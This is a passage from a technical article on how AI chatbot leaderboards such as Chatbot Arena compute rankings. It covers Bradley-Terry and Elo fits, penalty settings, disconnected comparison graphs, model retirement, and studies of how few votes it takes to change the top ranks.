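| 500 | 17 points | A, B, C |
| 1,000 | 0 | All tied |
| 2,000 | −14 points | C, B, A |

More votes do not remove the problem, because ten times as many battles in the same proportions would leave the gaps unchanged and shrink their standard errors. Even with 1,000, 1,000 and 100 battles, the standard error of A's lead over B is only about 11 points, so the 53-point lead would look clear on a leaderboard.

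The tie also depends on our choice to count every pair equally. A site whose operators care more about some matchups could reasonably choose differently.

Uneven matchmaking is normal on a real arena. Singh and colleagues collected about 150 battles a day from the site in early 2025. On one day, an unreleased model that they attributed to Google appeared in 52 of 152 battles. The highest daily share they found for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 5 of 151.

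### Retiring a model while the prompts change

The second simulation has four models and two kinds of task, which stand for different kinds of prompt. Singh and colleagues chose these chances, in which the first number is a win for the first model and the last a win for the second:

| Pair | Task 1: win, tie, loss | Task 2: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40%, 10%, 50% | 50%, 20%, 30% |
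| A and C | 40%, 0%, 60% | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| A and D | 60%, 0%, 40% | 80%, 0%, 20% |
| B and C | 70%, 0%, 30% | 60%, 0%, 40% |
| B and D | 90%, 0%, 10% | 20%, 0%, 80% |
| C and D | 70%, 0%, 30% | 10%, 0%, 90% |

D is the weakest model on Task 1, but it easily beats B and C on Task 2. The first 1,000 battles are mostly Task 1, and the mix shifts towards Task 2 in the next 1,000. In one version of the simulation all four models take part throughout, and in the other D is retired after the first 1,000 battles.

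Without the retirement, the final order was A, B, D, C. With it, the order was B, A, C, D. Separated groups cannot explain the difference, because all six pairs had already met in the first phase and the graph was still connected when D retired.

A simplified version shows where the change comes from. Let the first phase be all Task 1 and the second all Task 2, spread the battles evenly over the available pairs, count ties as half a win, and replace random results with their averages. The fits then give the same two orders that Singh and colleagues report:

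| Version | Order | Gaps between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| D stays | A, B, D, C | 9, 57 and 18 points |
| D retires halfway | B, A, C, D | 22, 46 and 139 points |

If D retires, its record contains only the task it is bad at, so it drops from 18 points above C to 139 points below.

A and B change places because D separates them on Task 2, where A beats D 80% of the time and B loses to D 80% of the time. If D retires, A misses those wins and B avoids those losses. B's wins from the first phase, when it beat D 90% of the time, still count in the ranking. If we leave out all of D's battles, A and B tie exactly.

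The Bradley-Terry formula cannot correct for this, because the win chances fit it so poorly. On Task 2, A is a 4-to-1 favourite against D, and D is a 4-to-1 favourite against B. Under the formula, these odds multiply, so A should be a 16-to-1 favourite against B, but the actual odds are 3 to 2, with ties split evenly.

With 2,000 battles, the standard error of the gap between two models is about 14 points in the version without retirement, so chance alone would reverse A's nine-point lead over B in about a quarter of runs. D's fall is far too large to be due to chance.

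Singh and colleagues treat the order without retirement as the true one. But it is true only for an equal mix of the two tasks. If every pair meets equally often, the order on each task alone is different again:

| Battles counted | Order |
|---|---|
| Task 1 only | B, C, A, D |
| Task 2 only | A, D, B, C |
| Both tasks equally | A, B, D, C |

At the end of the simulation, A is the best model for a Task 2 prompt and D is the second best. A ranking based on the full history of votes puts D third even if D is never retired, and last if it is. Keeping every model on the site would therefore fix only part of the problem. The rest comes from combining votes on old and new prompts into one score. To describe today's prompts, a leaderboard would have to give old votes less weight or rank the models separately for each kind of prompt.

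### From possible to actual

The two simulations each prove that a certain failure is possible, but not that it has happened on the site, because the researchers chose the strengths, schedules and tasks. Singh and colleagues write only that the comparison graph could become disconnected, and their slides from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, are just as cautious.

No model retires in the seven-model simulation. The researchers split the graph by deciding in advance which pairs could meet. Retirement, by contrast, only stops new battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), battles against retired models still count in the scores, even if those models no longer appear on the list. A retired model can therefore still link older models to newer ones.

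Retirement alone would split the graph only if every model in an older group left before meeting any model in a newer group. This is unlikely on a busy site, where a newcomer soon meets every active model. If there are 40 of them and the site pairs models evenly, the newcomer's first 1,000 votes include about 25 against each. A split is more plausible in a small category, such as a rarely used language, where a newcomer might get only a few votes before its opponents retire.

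Changing prompts are much easier to find. In the data Singh and colleagues collected, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. This shifted the mix of prompts, because the prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding or following instructions. Arena found that these votes favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat, so it added a term to the fit for each bias. Neither term adjusts for the different mix of prompts, and a model that retired before March 2026 has none of these votes.

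It is still unclear how much this matters. The simulated tasks are extreme, with B 382 points ahead of D on Task 1 and 241 points behind on Task 2. The gaps between real models may change much less from one kind of prompt to another. But only 34 points separated the first and fifteenth models in the Text Arena in November 2026, so even a small change in the prompts could reorder models near the top.

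### Arena's reply

Arena published a reply disputing other claims in the paper. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected that the paper's figure, which it quoted as 8.8%, left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download. The paper reports that 8.9% of the data went to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, which it counts separately. Arena also denied favouring large companies and argued that the different scores of two identical models were within each other's margin of error.

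The sharpest disagreement was over private testing, in which a company tries several unreleased versions of a model and publishes only the best. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points with 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said the paper had claimed 100 points or more. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulated gain depended entirely on the assumed variation between versions.

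The same objection applies to the retirement simulation, whose win chances are also assumed. The objection is a good reason to doubt the size of the effect, but it doesn't rule the effect out.

Arena's reply does not discuss the comparison graph or whether it is connected, nor does it discuss the seven models or the retirement of D. Arena did promise to mark retired models clearly, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* says that a public list has recorded them since 15 June 2025. The list is useful, but outsiders could not test whether the graph is connected without also knowing which opponents each model had faced.

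Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. For the circle of three models, giving every pair equal weight restores the tie, as long as every pair has been compared. If C and A have never been compared, there are no votes between them to reweight, and A stays 141 points above C.

Reweighting does not correct the retired model's rank either. In the simplified version of the second simulation, giving all six pairs equal weight leaves the order at B, A, C, D and widens B's lead over A from 22 points to about 56. D's battles count for more, but they all still come from Task 1.

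Anyone with the complete votes could check the connection directly. LMArena promised to share all the model names and votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025. Under its current policy, Arena commits only to sharing portions of the data from time to time.

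## What leaderboard software computes

Since 2023, Arena has scored models with Elo updates, then with a Bradley-Terry fit with a small ridge penalty, then with the same fit without the penalty. The choice of method hardly affects the published score of a model with thousands of votes against many opponents, but it determines the score of an undefeated model or a separate group of models.

### From Elo updates to a single fit

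The Elo system changes two ratings after every vote. Every model starts at 1,000, and after each battle its rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the Bradley-Terry chance of winning at the current ratings. Arena's code set K to 4.

Elo updates give every model a finite rating for any set of votes. Ten straight wins over opponents rated 1,000 raise a new model's rating from 1,000 to only 1,019. In each matchup, one model gains exactly as many points as the other loses, so a group of models compared only with each other keeps its average rating of 1,000, much as its average stays at zero under a ridge penalty.

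Elo ratings also depend on the order of the votes, because recent battles count more. The organisers found the ratings too variable, so they recalculated them for 1,000 random orderings. In December 2023 they switched to a Bradley-Terry fit. Chiang and colleagues explained that Arena has the full history of votes, so it doesn't need a method that updates one battle at a time, and that most AI models, unlike chess players, stay the same. The new scores were very similar to the old ones, and the confidence intervals were better.

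A fit that assumes unchanging models needs a separate entry for each version of a model, so the organisers gave GPT-4 two entries. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. The March version had left the site in June, so voters had never compared it with the models that arrived later. Chiang and colleagues listed these missing comparisons as a possible cause of the gap, along with a change in the site's users and a real preference for the older version. They then put the March version back on the site, where voters compared it directly with the June version, and its win rates held up over 1,000 new votes. Retesting an old version this way is possible only while it is still available.

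### The default penalty

The announcement described the new method as maximum likelihood estimation, but the code added a penalty. It used the logistic regression in scikit-learn, a free Python library, and left most settings at their defaults. By default, scikit-learn minimises

½ × Σ wᵢ² − log-likelihood

where the w are the regression coefficients. The first term is a ridge penalty.

To convert it into λ, we have to account for two features of Arena's code. First, the regression table had +ln 10 and −ln 10 where the earlier examples have +1 and −1. A coefficient w therefore equals θ/ln 10, and multiplying it by 400 gives Arena points. Second, the code entered every battle twice to deal with ties, so the log-likelihood was twice its usual size. Substituting θ/ln 10 for w and dividing everything by two gives a penalty of

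Σ θᵢ² / (4 × (ln 10)²)

so λ = 1/(4 × 5.30) ≈ 0.047 per original vote. This is about as strong as giving each model a fifth of a win and a fifth of a loss against an average opponent. As a prior, it assumes that models typically lie within about 566 points of the average. The size was a by-product of the units. With +1 and −1 in the table, the same default would have meant λ = 0.25.

A penalty of 0.047 has a negligible effect on a well-connected model. For example, if a model is 300 points above the average and has 1,000 votes against average opponents, its observed wins exceed its expected wins by 2λθ, or 0.16 of a win, which lowers its score by about 0.2 points.

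The penalty has a large effect where there are few votes. If a new model wins all ten of its battles against average opponents, the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite, but the default penalty puts the model 592 points above the average. The penalty also shrinks the gap between groups of models that have fought few battles against each other. Suppose 40 models, roughly the number on the site at the time, form two groups of 20. The models within each group are equally good, and one group has won nine of the ten battles between the groups. The gap between the groups is 382 points without a penalty and 220 with the default penalty. If there were no battles between the groups, any positive λ would give them equal averages.

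The code did not test whether the votes linked all the models. The penalty ensured that it would return a full list either way.

### Turning the penalty off

Arena had removed the penalty by the end of March 2024. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, a user, eduagarcia, asked about slight differences between the scores in Arena's public notebook and those on the leaderboard. Arena's team replied with the line of code used to compute the 29 March scores, which had the penalty set to "None". The notebook and leaderboard used the same data and settings, and the team traced the difference to numerical error.

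A fitting program stops once the slope of the log-likelihood is close enough to zero, and the tolerance defines how close. The team refitted the 511,252 battles with a much tighter tolerance, 10⁻⁸, and the scores then matched the notebook:

| Model | Default tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1254.64 | 1254.40 |
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 1251.88 | 1251.44 |
| GPT-4 (0125 preview) | 1249.17 | 1248.89 |
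| Bard (Gemini Pro) | 1204.35 | 1204.28 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1200.29 | 1200.06 |

The order of the five models stayed the same, and the first model's lead over the second changed by only 0.2 points. The team promised to use a tighter tolerance in the next release.

The same change would have had a far larger effect on an undefeated model. After k wins and no losses against average opponents, the slope for its score θ is k/(1 + exp(θ)), which shrinks tenfold each time the score rises by about ln 10, or 400 Arena points. If the program stops as soon as the slope falls below the tolerance, tightening the tolerance from scikit-learn's default of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ adds about 1,600 points to the score. A score that moves this much with the tolerance is a sign that no finite estimate exists.

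This test cannot detect separate groups, which keep the average they started with however tight the tolerance is.

### A faster fit

The next version replaced scikit-learn with custom code. Clayton cut the time for 100 bootstrap fits from 19 minutes to 8 seconds, with 138 models and about 1.7 million rows. Most rows repeated the same two models and the same result, so the new code stored each distinct row once with a count, which left about 22,000 rows. The code also accepted a result of one half, so it no longer needed two copies of every battle. Clayton's formula for the fit has no penalty.

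Clayton first resampled the merged rows, and the results differed greatly from the original method's. Each merged row contains every vote with the same result between two models, so leaving one out can delete an arrow based on hundreds of wins. He then drew a random count for each merged row instead, which is equivalent to resampling individual votes.

According to Clayton, the leaderboard published the median of the 100 resampled scores. If only one recorded loss keeps a model's score finite, we would expect about 37 of the 100 resamples to omit that loss and give an infinite score. The median would still be finite, so readers would not see these failures.

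### A penalty to make the solution unique

The organisers have also recommended a penalty openly. In 2024, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Arena described a fit for battles in which each side has several parts, such as an AI agent that combines a model, tools and a framework. Each part gets its own score, and the fit includes the penalty

λ × ‖θ‖ₚ

Usually p is 1 or 2. When p is 1, ‖θ‖ₚ is the sum of the scores' absolute values, and when p is 2, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Arena says the penalty is meant to prevent overfitting and "to ensure that the solution is unique".

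The solution is always unique with p = 2, for much the same reason as under ridge, but it may not be with p = 1. Suppose A beat B 3–1, C beat D 60–40, and neither A nor B was compared with C or D. As long as zero lies between A's and B's scores, their absolute values add up to the gap between them, so the solution fixes the size of the gap but not its position. With a weak penalty, A can lie anywhere from 0 to 191 points above zero and C anywhere from 0 to 70, so either can rank first. Groups with an odd number of models don't have this problem, because the penalty puts the middle model at zero.

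The solution may also not be unique when the software ranks agents. If a model and a tool always appear together, the votes determine the sum of their scores but not how to divide it. With p = 2, the penalty splits the sum equally, whatever each contributed. With p = 1, any division works as long as neither score has the opposite sign to the sum.

Arena used this method for its Agent Arena project, and for RedTeam Arena it used a version that updates after every vote. The main leaderboard uses a different formula. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) adds terms for answer length and for headers, bold text and lists, and the published formula contains no penalty.

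Li and colleagues divide the log-likelihood by the number of votes. This doesn't move the peak, but it would change the effect of any penalty a programmer added. A coefficient of 0.01 on an averaged log-likelihood is equivalent to λ = 0.05 with five votes and λ = 10,000 with a million. We therefore can't interpret a coefficient in a settings file without knowing the units of the scores and whether the program sums or averages over the votes.

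### Arena-Rank

All of Arena's current leaderboards use Arena-Rank, the open-source package that replaced the older code. According to LMArena's announcement, the main changes are that the package reweights for models with fewer battles, computes confidence intervals from a formula instead of the bootstrap, and runs more than 30 times as fast as the old version. The announcement mentions neither a penalty nor a check that the votes link the models. Its example passes only the number of models to the fitting function, so any penalty would come from the package's defaults.

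A user can test for a penalty with a few invented votes. Let D beat C five times, with no other battles, and divide D's lead in Arena points by 173.7 to get g. If the program uses ridge, then

λ = 5 / (g × (1 + exp(g)))

The old default penalty, λ = 0.047, gives a lead of 592 points. With no penalty, the lead keeps growing as the solver's tolerance tightens.

A second test uses the two pairs from the example above. A program that checks for missing links should warn that the order of A and C is undetermined. A program that starts from equal scores and doesn't check will usually put A 60 points ahead of C, with or without a weak ridge penalty.

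Reweighting can raise an undefeated model's score. Suppose a new model has won all ten of its battles, and each counts ten times because the site rarely selects those pairs. The ten wins then count as 100 in the fit. With λ = 0.047, this raises the model's score from 592 to 920 points above the average.

Arena argues that anyone can audit the leaderboard using its open code and the votes it releases. Such an audit can show that Ford's condition holds for the full set of votes, but not that it fails. If the released votes make the win graph strongly connected, the full set does too, because extra votes only add arrows. But an arrow missing from the released votes may exist in the votes Arena has kept private.

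### Raw rank and rank spread

The leaderboard now shows two kinds of rank. As Arena defines them, the raw rank is a model's position by score. The rank spread runs from the best rank the model could have to the worst, given all the confidence intervals:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

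The sample top ten that LMArena includes with the Arena-Rank package shows how the software calculates a model's best and worst possible ranks. The second model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 1,098, with an interval from 1,082 to 1,114. Only the first model's interval lies entirely above this range, so the preview's best possible rank is 2. Five of the other nine models have upper limits above 1,082, so its worst possible rank among these ten is 6.

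Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser test than overlapping intervals. In the sample, DeepSeek R1's interval ends at 1,081.78, just below the start of the preview's. But R1's best possible rank is 3, which is inside the preview's spread of 2 to 6, so Arena counts the two models as tied.

Both ranks depend only on the scores and intervals, so they can reveal a missing link only if the intervals do. The sandwich formula, which Chatbot Arena adopted in 2024, does not widen the intervals when no vote compares a model in one group with a model in the other. It estimates the noise in the scores from the difference between each vote's result and its fitted chance. Every vote pulls one model up and another down by the same amount. If both are in the same group, the group's average doesn't move, so the formula assigns no uncertainty to that average. Bootstrap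 intervals don't widen either, because every resample gives both groups equal averages again.

The seven simulated models from *The Leaderboard Illusion* show the result. Five pairs met, leaving A, B, D and E in one group and C, F and G in the other. Applying the sandwich formula and Arena's definitions to those votes gives:

| Model | Raw rank | Rank spread | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
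| B | 2 | 2–3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2–3 | 3 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5–6 | 4 |
| G | 6 | 5–6 | 7 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Four models have the wrong raw rank, and none of their rank spreads includes the true rank. F appears to be fourth with no uncertainty, although the votes provide no evidence about how F compares with D. A valid spread would have to allow for any shift in one group's scores relative to the other's.

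Other formulas are less misleading. The simplest one inverts the information matrix, which has no inverse when the groups are separate, so a program might stop with an error. But many programs use the pseudo-inverse instead, which also sets the uncertainty between the groups to zero.

An undefeated model can also get an interval that is much too narrow. With the old default penalty, the model with ten wins out of ten scores 592 points above the average, and the sandwich formula gives an interval of about 85 points either way. The formula estimates little noise because all ten results agree with the fit. A standard exact calculation for the same record gives a lower limit of about 140 points above the average and no upper limit.

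### Settings in other tools

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) uses battles judged by an AI model to estimate how people would rate other models. It applies a ridge penalty with λ fixed at 0.01. Each tie becomes two rows of weight one half, so the log-likelihood keeps its normal size and λ needs no conversion. With roughly 900 battles per model, the penalty would move a rating that is 300 points above the average by about 0.05 points, which is negligible compared with the 17.9-point average error of the paper's best ratings.

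*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* describes the only one of these programs that tests for a disconnected comparison graph. The program first fits with a penalty coefficient λ of 10⁻⁸, then refits with 10⁻⁴ if the graph is disconnected or if any score is more than 20 from zero, a sign of a faulty fit. The refit still gives separate groups the same average. The score test can miss an undefeated model, because one with ten wins over average opponents scores only 17.2 when λ is 10⁻⁸. The risk is small in that study, because the program samples all pairs equally and collects many votes. The program is also only a baseline for comparison with the study's own method.

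For real votes, the same study avoids missing links by keeping only the largest set of models in which every pair has at least one decisive vote on every type of task. In one Arena dataset, this leaves 35 of 52 models and discards 26% of the decisive votes. The study's method requires this rule because it averages a model's win rates over all opponents. For a Bradley-Terry fit, a chain of battles linking the models is enough.

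Scorio, a package for ranking models by their benchmark answers, treats each question as a battle between every pair of models. One model beats another when it answers correctly and the other doesn't. If both are right or both are wrong, they tie, and the standard Bradley-Terry function ignores ties. Every model answers the same questions, so two models with no decisive battle between them got the same questions right. The models can therefore split into groups with no decisive battles between them only if all of them got the same questions right, and in that case Scorio gives them equal scores.

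One-way results can still occur in Scorio, for instance when one model solves every question that any other model solves and at least one more than each of them. The standard function has no penalty and no connection check, but it keeps scores within 30 of the average (about 5,200 Arena points). A second function adds a normal prior with a default variance of 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5.

*elo calculation*, a script on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, fits without a penalty. If there are no votes, or all the outcomes in the regression table are the same, it gives every model the starting rating. This check prevents a crash, since scikit-learn cannot fit a single outcome, but two separate groups of models that each have wins in both directions would normally pass it.

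The table below shows the score each setting gives a new model that has won all ten of its battles, assuming that its opponents are average and have so many other votes that their scores stay fixed:

| Program | λ per vote | Points above the average |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's Elo updates, K = 4 | None | 19 |
| Scorio with its default prior | 0.5 | 284 |
| Arena, December 2023 | 0.047 | 592 |
| Kargi and Salinas | 0.01 | 810 |
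| *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, refit | 10⁻⁴ | 1,505 |
| *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, first fit | 10⁻⁸ | 2,985 |
| Arena, March 2024 | 0 | No finite score, so the result depends on the tolerance |

Every row uses the same ten votes. If the best existing model on a list is 300 points above the average, the new model would rank first under five of the seven settings, and below that model under Elo updates or Scorio's prior.

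## What real votes show about the order

A leaderboard's order can be unreliable for three reasons. The votes may not determine it, because some of the models are linked by no battles or only by one-way results. The votes may determine it so weakly that a few votes either way would change it. Or the Bradley-Terry formula may fit the votes badly, in which case more votes of the same kind won't help. Simulations have shown that an undetermined order is possible, but most of the evidence from real votes concerns weakly determined orders and poor fits.

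### Has a real arena come apart?

Singh and colleagues argue that Chatbot Arena's comparison graph could become disconnected because so many models leave the site, but they do not show that it has. Their evidence is a count of inactive models. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They call all 205 silently deprecated, but some of those must be on the retired list, because 205 and 47 add up to more than 243. At least 158 inactive models were missing from the list.

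Under its rule at the time, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues object that nobody could check this rule, because it did not define a series, name a source for prices or make clear whether one condition was enough. The current rule, last updated on 30 April 2026, is looser. Arena reserves the right to retire models and gives three example reasons: the public has lost access to the model, its series has a newer model, or several providers offer cheaper and strictly better ones. The rule no longer includes a minimum of 3,000 votes.

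Other parts of the current policy help keep the comparison graph connected, although neither rule refers to it. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, so unreleased models cannot be compared only with one another. A new public model must also stay available for at least 30 days to keep its place on the leaderboard, which normally gives it time to be compared with the models already there.

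The number of inactive models is a poor guide to whether votes connect all the models, because votes involving retired models stay in the data. The 38 models still active in spring 2025 could be linked to all the others through earlier battles.

One-way results are also rare because ties are common. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 35% of the votes between models from different companies and 44% of those between versions of the same model. At a rate of 35%, the chance that two models never tie in 20 votes is only 0.02%, and a single tie gives arrows both ways between them.

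Small categories have less protection because each model gets fewer battles. In a language with 40 active models and 30 votes a month, a model that stays for six months would get about nine battles. If it wins three quarters of its decisive votes and ties are as common as above, it has a 0.2% chance of winning all nine, compared with 7.5% if there were no ties. With only five votes a month, the average would fall to 1.5 battles, and more than a fifth of the models would have none.

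Bakshi and colleagues' figures for a newer set of votes, from April to July 2025, imply that at least 44 of the 53 models are in one component of the comparison graph, although they do not count components themselves. Of the 1,378 possible pairs, 981 have at least 30 decisive votes. If the largest component had only 43 models, it would contain at most 903 pairs, and the ten models outside it could add at most 45, for a total of 948. With 44 models in the largest component, the other nine could form a separate group only if all but one of the possible pairs within the two groups had at least 30 decisive votes and no pair across them had ever been compared.

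The same argument proves much less about the larger, older set, where 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs have at least 50 decisive votes. Three separate groups of 43 models could contain that many pairs, so the count alone doesn't prove that the set is connected. The 35 models that *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* kept from one Arena dataset were connected, because every pair had decisive votes.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) studies five sets of votes on AI models and two sets of sports results. It fits the scores without a ridge penalty and fixes only one score at zero. Its method inverts the information matrix, so the seven comparison graphs were connected unless the software used a pseudo-inverse, although the paper does not state that they were.

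None of these papers reports the number of strong components for a whole leaderboard or for a single language or category. The evidence suggests that the votes determine the order of the main leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether they do so for the small categories.

### A first place that depended on two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top of a leaderboard. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of each vote separately. For a chosen pair of models, counting a vote moves the gap between them by roughly

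(result − fitted chance) × (effect of one extra win in that battle on the gap)

and deleting the vote moves the gap back by the same amount. Surprising results therefore matter most. The program sorts the votes by this estimate, deletes the ones that most support the current order, and refits the scores. To test the top five, for example, it compares models inside the top five with models outside it, starting with the closest pair.

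The refit confirms every reversal the program reports. But a smaller set of votes might also reverse the order, so the published numbers are upper limits on how many votes are needed. If the program finds no set that reverses the order, the order may still be fragile, because votes that have little effect individually can change it together.

In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes was enough to exchange first and second place. Both places belonged to previews of GPT-4, known as 1106 and 0125. The deleted votes were losses by the 0125 preview to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. (The paper is inconsistent about which preview originally came first, but deleting a model's losses can only help it, so 0125 must have been second.)

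One of the two voters had asked how to make Python classes installable and preferred an answer that broke off mid-word. The other had asked for C++ projects for a student's CV and preferred a list that was mostly about AI applications. Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which chose the GPT-4 preview's answer each time.

Lower places were just as easy to change. Three deletions changed which models were in the top five, and one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty, though changing the top three took 29.

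### How to read the two-vote result

Huang and colleagues also deleted votes at random. The same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials when they removed 1% of the votes, and in 97% of trials when they removed 0.1%.

Deleting a random 1% of the votes typically moves the gap between two models' scores by about a tenth of its standard error. The lead survived 77% of these deletions, so it must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. If the true lead is that small, a fresh set of votes would put the better model first only about 53% of the time. The two models were effectively tied, so first place is fragile under any method that ranks one above the other.

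The percentage of votes deleted can also mislead. Suppose two models have 1,800 battles each, which is the average in this dataset, and the average battle contributes 0.2 to the information. The standard error of the gap between them is then about 13 Arena points. If the lower model lost a battle that it had a 90% chance of winning, deleting that loss raises its score by about 0.9/360, or 0.43 points. If it has enough such losses, closing the gap takes about this many deletions:

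| Lead | In standard errors | Deletions needed | Share of 57,477 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.08 | 3 | 0.005% |
| 13 points | 1 | 30 | 0.05% |
| 26 points | 2 | 60 | 0.1% |

A lead of two standard errors passes the usual significance test, yet deleting 0.1% of the votes can erase it. With 100 times as many votes, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and erasing a lead of two standard errors takes about 600 deletions, or 0.01% of the votes. By this measure the order looks ten times as fragile, even though the evidence for it is just as strong.

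Huang and colleagues argue that their test is useful even alongside standard errors. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the votes are independent draws from one population, but one person may cast many votes, and the prompts depend on who visits the site. Their test, which deletes votes, doesn't need that assumption. It also identifies the votes that determine a model's rank, which helps anyone who has to remove careless or dishonest ones.

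The same test can be run with ranks calculated from confidence intervals, which allow several models to share first place. For the Chatbot Arena votes, 29 deletions were enough to add another model to the group in first place. This is a weaker change than replacing the leader, and it can take fewer deletions. In Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, it took 25 deletions, while replacing the leader took 61.

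### Deleting, reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversed and added votes. Reversing a loss helps a model more than deleting it, because the model gains a whole win. If the model had a 50% chance of winning that battle, deleting the loss helps only half as much.

The two studies used nearly the same data, and their results for first place can be compared directly:

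| Results | Judged by | Total | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 | – | – |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
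| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| MT-Bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | – | – |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

For WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages built by models, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 deletions, while Huang and colleagues had found a set of 18. This difference shows how approximate these searches are. The smaller number in each row is closer to the true minimum, which may be even lower.

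AI judges do not make a leaderboard consistently more or less fragile than human judges do. In Chatbot Arena, changing the leader required deleting two votes when humans judged and nine when AI judged, but changing the top three required deleting 29 votes when humans judged and 24 when AI judged. In MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, the order from human votes was harder to change at every rank tested.

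Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert voters and its questions. That may be part of the reason, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. Chatbot Arena has 17 times as many votes as MT-Bench, so deleting the same number of votes removes a much larger share of MT-Bench's total. But MT-Bench compares only six models, so each still has about 1,100 battles, not far below the Chatbot Arena average of 1,800.

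The basketball results also count against blaming careless voters. Basketball games aren't decided by votes, yet 17 of 109,892 records determined which team came first. A close contest at the top is enough to make first place depend on so few records. Huang and colleagues confirmed this for Chatbot Arena. When they removed every battle of the second-placed model, it took 38 deletions to change the leader. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63.

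Adding votes can change the leader even if every added vote goes to the higher-scoring of the two models compared. In Chatbot Arena, nine such votes were enough. In MT-Bench, Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, adding up to 5% more votes did not change the leader.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which the lower model's whole confidence interval must end up above the other's. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes was enough to swap the models, but meeting the stricter test took 19 deletions. Across the datasets, the stricter test took on average 13 times as many changes as a swap. However, the researchers chose the boundary in each dataset that was closest to meeting the stricter test, so other places may be harder to reverse.

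A few votes have much less effect on the list as a whole. Reversing 30 well-chosen votes in Chatbot Arena changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs formed by its 64 models. A few votes also cannot settle a close contest, since adding 25 well-chosen votes reduced the total uncertainty in the scores by only about 1%.

### Removing a model and all its votes

In another test, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from each dataset, along with every vote it took part in. In Chatbot Arena, this deleted 6.2% of the votes. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places, and the top ten changed by five models. In MT-Bench, the removal deleted 30% of the votes but did not change the order of the remaining models.

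This test measures the effect of erasing a model's battle history. The paper presents it as the effect of retiring a model, but Arena still counts a retired model's battles. The results are a good reason to keep doing so, since erasing a model can remove some of the paths that link the others. Erasing the models with the most battles tended to have the largest effect.

In the basketball data, removing one team with only 0.5% of the game records changed the ranks of 27 others, one of them by 13 places. The team could have had this much influence if it were an important link between groups of teams, but the paper does not report how the removal changed the graph.

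### Where similar models break the formula

Deleting votes tests how firmly the data support an order, assuming that the Bradley-Terry formula is the right way to combine them. Bakshi and colleagues tested the formula itself. They gave each pair of models a multiplier k:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (θᵢ − θⱼ)

For models from different companies, k is 1. The fit estimates one value of k for versions of the same model, one for different sizes in the same generation, and one for other models from the same company. If the ordinary formula were right, all three would also be 1.

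| Pair | 2023–24 votes, ties left out | 2023–24 votes, ties as half wins | 2025 votes, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Different sizes | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Others from the same company | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

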